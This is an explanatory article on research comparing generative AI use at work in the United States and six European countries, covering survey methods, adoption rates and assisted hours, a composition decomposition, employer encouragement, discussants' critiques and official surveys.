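In early 2026, 43% of US workers used generative AI for their job, compared with an average of 32% in six European countries. Both figures come from *Mind the Gap*, by Bick, Blandin, Deming, Fuchs-Schündeln and Jessen, which also compares firm surveys. The headline figures from those surveys put Europe ahead of the US, but only because the European survey asks about more kinds of use. The paper's worker data come from a single questionnaire, so differences in wording cannot explain the gap between countries.

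### One questionnaire in seven countries

Bick and colleagues adapted the RPS for the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands. They surveyed about 5,000 workers per country in May and June 2025 and about 3,000 in January and February 2026. Respondents came from Bilendi's online panels, while the regular US survey uses Qualtrics.

Respondents in every country read the RPS definition of generative AI and answered the RPS question about using it for their job. The team copied questions from each country's official labour force survey to decide who counted as employed. The sample covers people aged 18 to 67 (63 in France) who had worked in the previous week. As in the RPS, the team weighted the answers to match official figures and corrected them for the question-order bias. This bias appeared again when the team repeated the experiment in 2026.

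The rates below for the Netherlands, Germany and France come from a chart in Sadun's (2026) *Discussion of Mind the Gap*, a response to that paper at a Brookings Institution conference.

| Country | Work adoption rate | Assisted-hours share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 43.0% | 5.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.3% | About half the US share |
| Netherlands | 36% | About half the US share |
| Sweden | 33–34%* | About half the US share |
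| Germany | 33% | Under a third of the US share |
| France | 31% | Under a third of the US share |
| Italy | 25.6% | Under a third of the US share |

*Inferred from the European average and Sweden's rank above Germany.

The US rate is almost the same as the 43.4% in the regular RPS that quarter, but the match is partly luck. Adoption in the Bilendi sample had risen by 3.6 points since mid-2025, which implies a starting rate of 39.4%, compared with 35.1% in the regular RPS at that time. Two panels can therefore differ by about four points even when the same economists write the questions. Using one survey company in all seven countries makes the rates easier to compare, but its German volunteers may be more or less interested in software than its American ones. An error of four points would leave most of the 17-point gap between the United States and Italy, but it could account for more than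 half of the seven-point gap between the United States and the United Kingdom.

Adoption rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points in Germany, France and Italy, and Bick and colleagues conclude that countries are diverging. With these sample sizes, the difference between the US rise and the rise in any one of these countries is close to what chance could produce, so a third survey wave would be useful.

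### Heavier use in the United States

The United States leads Europe by much more in AI-assisted work hours than in the share of workers who use AI. Bick and colleagues estimate that between 1.5% and 2.8% of work hours are assisted in the European countries, which implies an average of roughly 2.2%. The US share is about 2.4 times that average, but the US adoption rate is only 1.3 times the European rate. Most of the difference in hours therefore comes from heavier use per user. Dividing the share of hours by the share of users gives about 12% of a user's work time in the United States, 7 to 8% in the United Kingdom, Sweden and the Netherlands, and 5 to 7% in the other three countries.

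The figures for time saved differ less. US workers reported saving 2.3% of all work hours, compared with an average of 1.4% in Europe, where it ranged from 1.0% in France to 1.8% in the United Kingdom. Among people who had used AI in the previous week, savings were 6.1% of work hours in the United States and at least 4.8% everywhere else. It is odd that American users spend nearly twice as much of their time with AI but save at most 27% more. One possible reason is that the economists count the top savings bracket as five hours here.

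The 5.2% is also not comparable with the RPS hours series, because Bick and colleagues replaced the ranges with fixed values for the international survey. They count "more than 4 hours" a day as exactly four, and "some days" as half of a person's working days. Someone who uses a chatbot for more than four hours on each of five eight-hour days counts for 20 hours a week under these rules and about 30 in the RPS. The international rules would give about 3.3% instead of 4.2% for the US answers from November 2024.

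### What the mix of workers explains

Two countries can have different adoption rates even if people in the same job behave identically. The table shows two invented countries.

| Occupation group | Rate in both countries | Share of workers in A | Share of workers in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals and managers | 70% | 40% | 25% |
| Clerical and sales workers | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Manual and service workers | 10% | 30% | 45% |
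| All workers | – | 43% use AI | 34% use AI |

The whole nine-point gap is due to the countries' different mix of occupations. Country B has 15 points fewer professionals, which lowers its rate by 10.5 points, and 15 points more manual and service workers, which raises it by 1.5 points.

Now suppose that only 60% of B's professionals use AI. B's rate falls to 31.5%, and the gap grows to 11.5 points. An Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, the standard method for splitting such a gap, has two parts:

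Composition = sum over groups of (A's share − B's share) × A's rate = 9 points

Remainder = sum over groups of B's share × (A's rate − B's rate) = 25% × 10 = 2.5 points

Composition then explains 78% of the gap. But the calculation could equally use B's rates in the first part and A's shares in the second. Composition would then account for 7.5 points, or 65%. Neither version is wrong, so the result depends partly on which country serves as the standard. (The formula printed in the April version of *Mind the Gap* combines US rates in the first part with US shares in the second. Those parts don't generally add up to the gap, so this is presumably a misprint.)

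Bick and colleagues compare other countries with the United States, accounting for workers' age, sex, education, occupation, industry and workplace size. They pool both survey waves and exclude the self-employed. The average gap is 10.9 percentage points, and differences in workforce composition explain 6.1 points of it, or 55%. Occupation, industry and workplace size account for two thirds of the explained portion, and demographics account for the rest.

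Individual countries differ widely from the average. The St. Louis Fed's *Why Does AI Adoption Differ So Much across Countries?* (2026) reports that with the U.S. mix of workers, Sweden would have nearly the same adoption rate as the United States, but the United Kingdom would fall further behind.

The 55% estimate may be too high. In the Brookings podcast *Why is the U.S. outpacing European countries in AI adoption?* (2026), Blandin attributed "between a third and a half" of the gap to composition, two weeks after Bick and colleagues had revised the working paper. The estimate also takes the mix of workers from the survey itself, whose weights do not use industry or occupation. Industry shares in the survey match official data imperfectly, with an average correlation of 0.79, so errors in the sample's makeup can carry over into the composition estimate.

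### Encouragement from employers

The economists' second explanation is management. They asked workers whether their employer rewards and promotes people for good performance and acts on poor performance. Workers whose employer scored one standard deviation higher on these questions were 9.6 percentage points more likely to use generative AI.

However, that relationship disappears once the economists account for whether employers encourage AI use, provide AI tools and offer training. Among workers with no AI tools or training from their employer, 47% used AI if their employer encouraged it and 10% if it didn't. Among those with tools but no encouragement or training, 21% used AI. Training did not predict use after the economists accounted for encouragement and tools. In the United States, 48% of workers reported encouragement, twice the share in France and Italy.

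The decomposition therefore adds encouragement rather than the management score. Composition and encouragement together explain more than 95% of the gap in five of the six European countries and 67% in the sixth, the United Kingdom. On average, about 10% of the gap remains unexplained.

Encouragement alone accounts for 80% of the average gap, according to the paper. That figure and the 55% for composition add up to more than 100% because they overlap. For example, large firms may be more likely to encourage AI use, so the composition figure would attribute to workplace size some of the same gap that the 80% attributes to encouragement. One of Sadun's slides instead describes the 80% as a share of what composition leaves unexplained, which would make encouragement much less important.

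US workers use AI more than European workers only in workplaces with more than 10 employees, which also suggests that employers explain the gap.

But encouragement may be partly a result of adoption. A manager whose staff already use chatbots has more reason to promote them, and a worker who uses one is more likely to remember being encouraged to. Either effect would make encouragement a strong predictor of use even if it changed nobody's behaviour. An employer could test whether encouragement increases use by promoting AI in a random half of its offices.

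### What the discussants questioned

Demirer (2026), in *Discussion of Mind the Gap*, points out that private use also differs. In the United States, 61% of workers use generative AI outside their job, compared with 43 to 55% in the European countries. Employer encouragement cannot directly explain this difference, but it could do so indirectly, since the RPS evidence suggests that use at work leads to private use. Demirer instead suggests that people who never try AI privately are less likely to start using it at work.

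Demirer also raises regulation as a possible factor, but the decomposition does not measure it. Demirer's own research found that European firms' use of IT fell by 20% relative to US firms after the EU's data protection law took effect. Most AI product features also reach Europe later. A firm worried about data rules might well decide not to encourage AI use, so regulation could be a cause of the difference in encouragement rather than a competing explanation.

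Sadun asks the same question more generally. European employers may be making a sensible choice if they encourage AI less because their labour laws and workers' skills make it less profitable. But better management could narrow the gap if employers lack information or face resistance from experts on their staff. Sadun also doubts that the size of the gap is settled, because other surveys put the United States ahead by different amounts.

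Bick and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational, and leave open whether good management leads firms to promote AI or both reflect some underlying trait. They argue against the idea that performance pay simply drives workers to find AI for themselves, because the management score adds nothing once they account for encouragement and tools. They also suggest that encouragement may work by making people aware of AI and its uses. These findings don't explain why US employers encourage AI use more.

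### Official surveys of individuals

Eurostat's yearly survey of households and individuals is the broadest official source. It covers people aged 16 to 74 in all EU countries and several others. The 2025 survey asked whether they had used generative AI tools "to create content" in the last three months, and those who said yes could tick private, work or educational purposes.

Eurostat's rates of generative AI use for work correlate at 0.88 across countries with those of Bick and colleagues. The levels differ by about three points in France, Sweden and the Netherlands, but by 9.9 points in Germany and 12.5 in Italy. Eurostat's Italian figure looks too low, because it implies that only 19.9% of people had used generative AI for any purpose in the previous three months. A year earlier, an Italian consumer survey had found that 20.1% had used it in the previous month.

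The European Working Conditions Survey of 2024 also asked workers about generative AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* compares the survey's results with firms' answers in 31 countries. Slovenian firms report about as much AI use as German and Austrian firms, but Slovenian workers report only about half as much as workers in those two countries. Some Slovenian firms may run AI in the background, where employees never see it.

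For the United Kingdom, the official source that Bick and colleagues use asks firms, so their 36.3% for workers relies on the volunteer panel.

| Source | What people report | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues, seven countries | Use for the job, days and time last week, hours saved | Users, assisted hours, hours saved |
| Eurostat, individuals | Any use in three months, and its purpose | Users |
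| *From Exposure to Adoption*, 31 countries | Use of generative AI at work | Users |
| Bank of Korea survey | Change in time needed for tasks | Hours saved |

The German survey used in the study of comparative advantage also measures use, while the Danish administrative records include hours worked but not hours spent using a chatbot. Only the first source in the table can be used to compare hours of AI-assisted work between countries.

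Users' time with AI varies by a factor of about two across the seven countries where it has been measured, so multiplying Eurostat's share of users by a typical user's hours would give only a rough estimate for other countries. If 25% of a country's workers use AI, the share of work hours assisted by AI would be 1.25% at the lowest measured intensity of use and 3% at the US intensity.

### What a common hours series would need

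To compare countries, surveys must first define generative AI use the same way. Someone who only asks a chatbot for facts uses generative AI under the RPS wording, but might not think of this as using it "to create content". Surveys would also need the same rule for whether AI features inside other software count.

Surveys in different countries would also need a common recall period. The Italian consumer survey found that 36.7% of people had used AI in the past year and 20.1% in the past month. The previous week is the natural choice for measuring hours, because labour force surveys already ask how long people worked in that week.

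Finally, the surveys would need to use the same time brackets and the same method for converting them into hours, since the two methods used by Bick and colleagues give results about a fifth apart when applied to the same answers. Splitting the top bracket, for example at six hours a day, would make the results depend less on the method.

Bick and colleagues propose adding AI questions to a special module of the CPS, like the one on computers that began in 1984. If Eurostat's survey of individuals used the same module, both surveys would need to ask how many days people used generative AI for work last week and how long they used it on those days. They would also need to ask everyone, including non-users, how many hours they worked in total.
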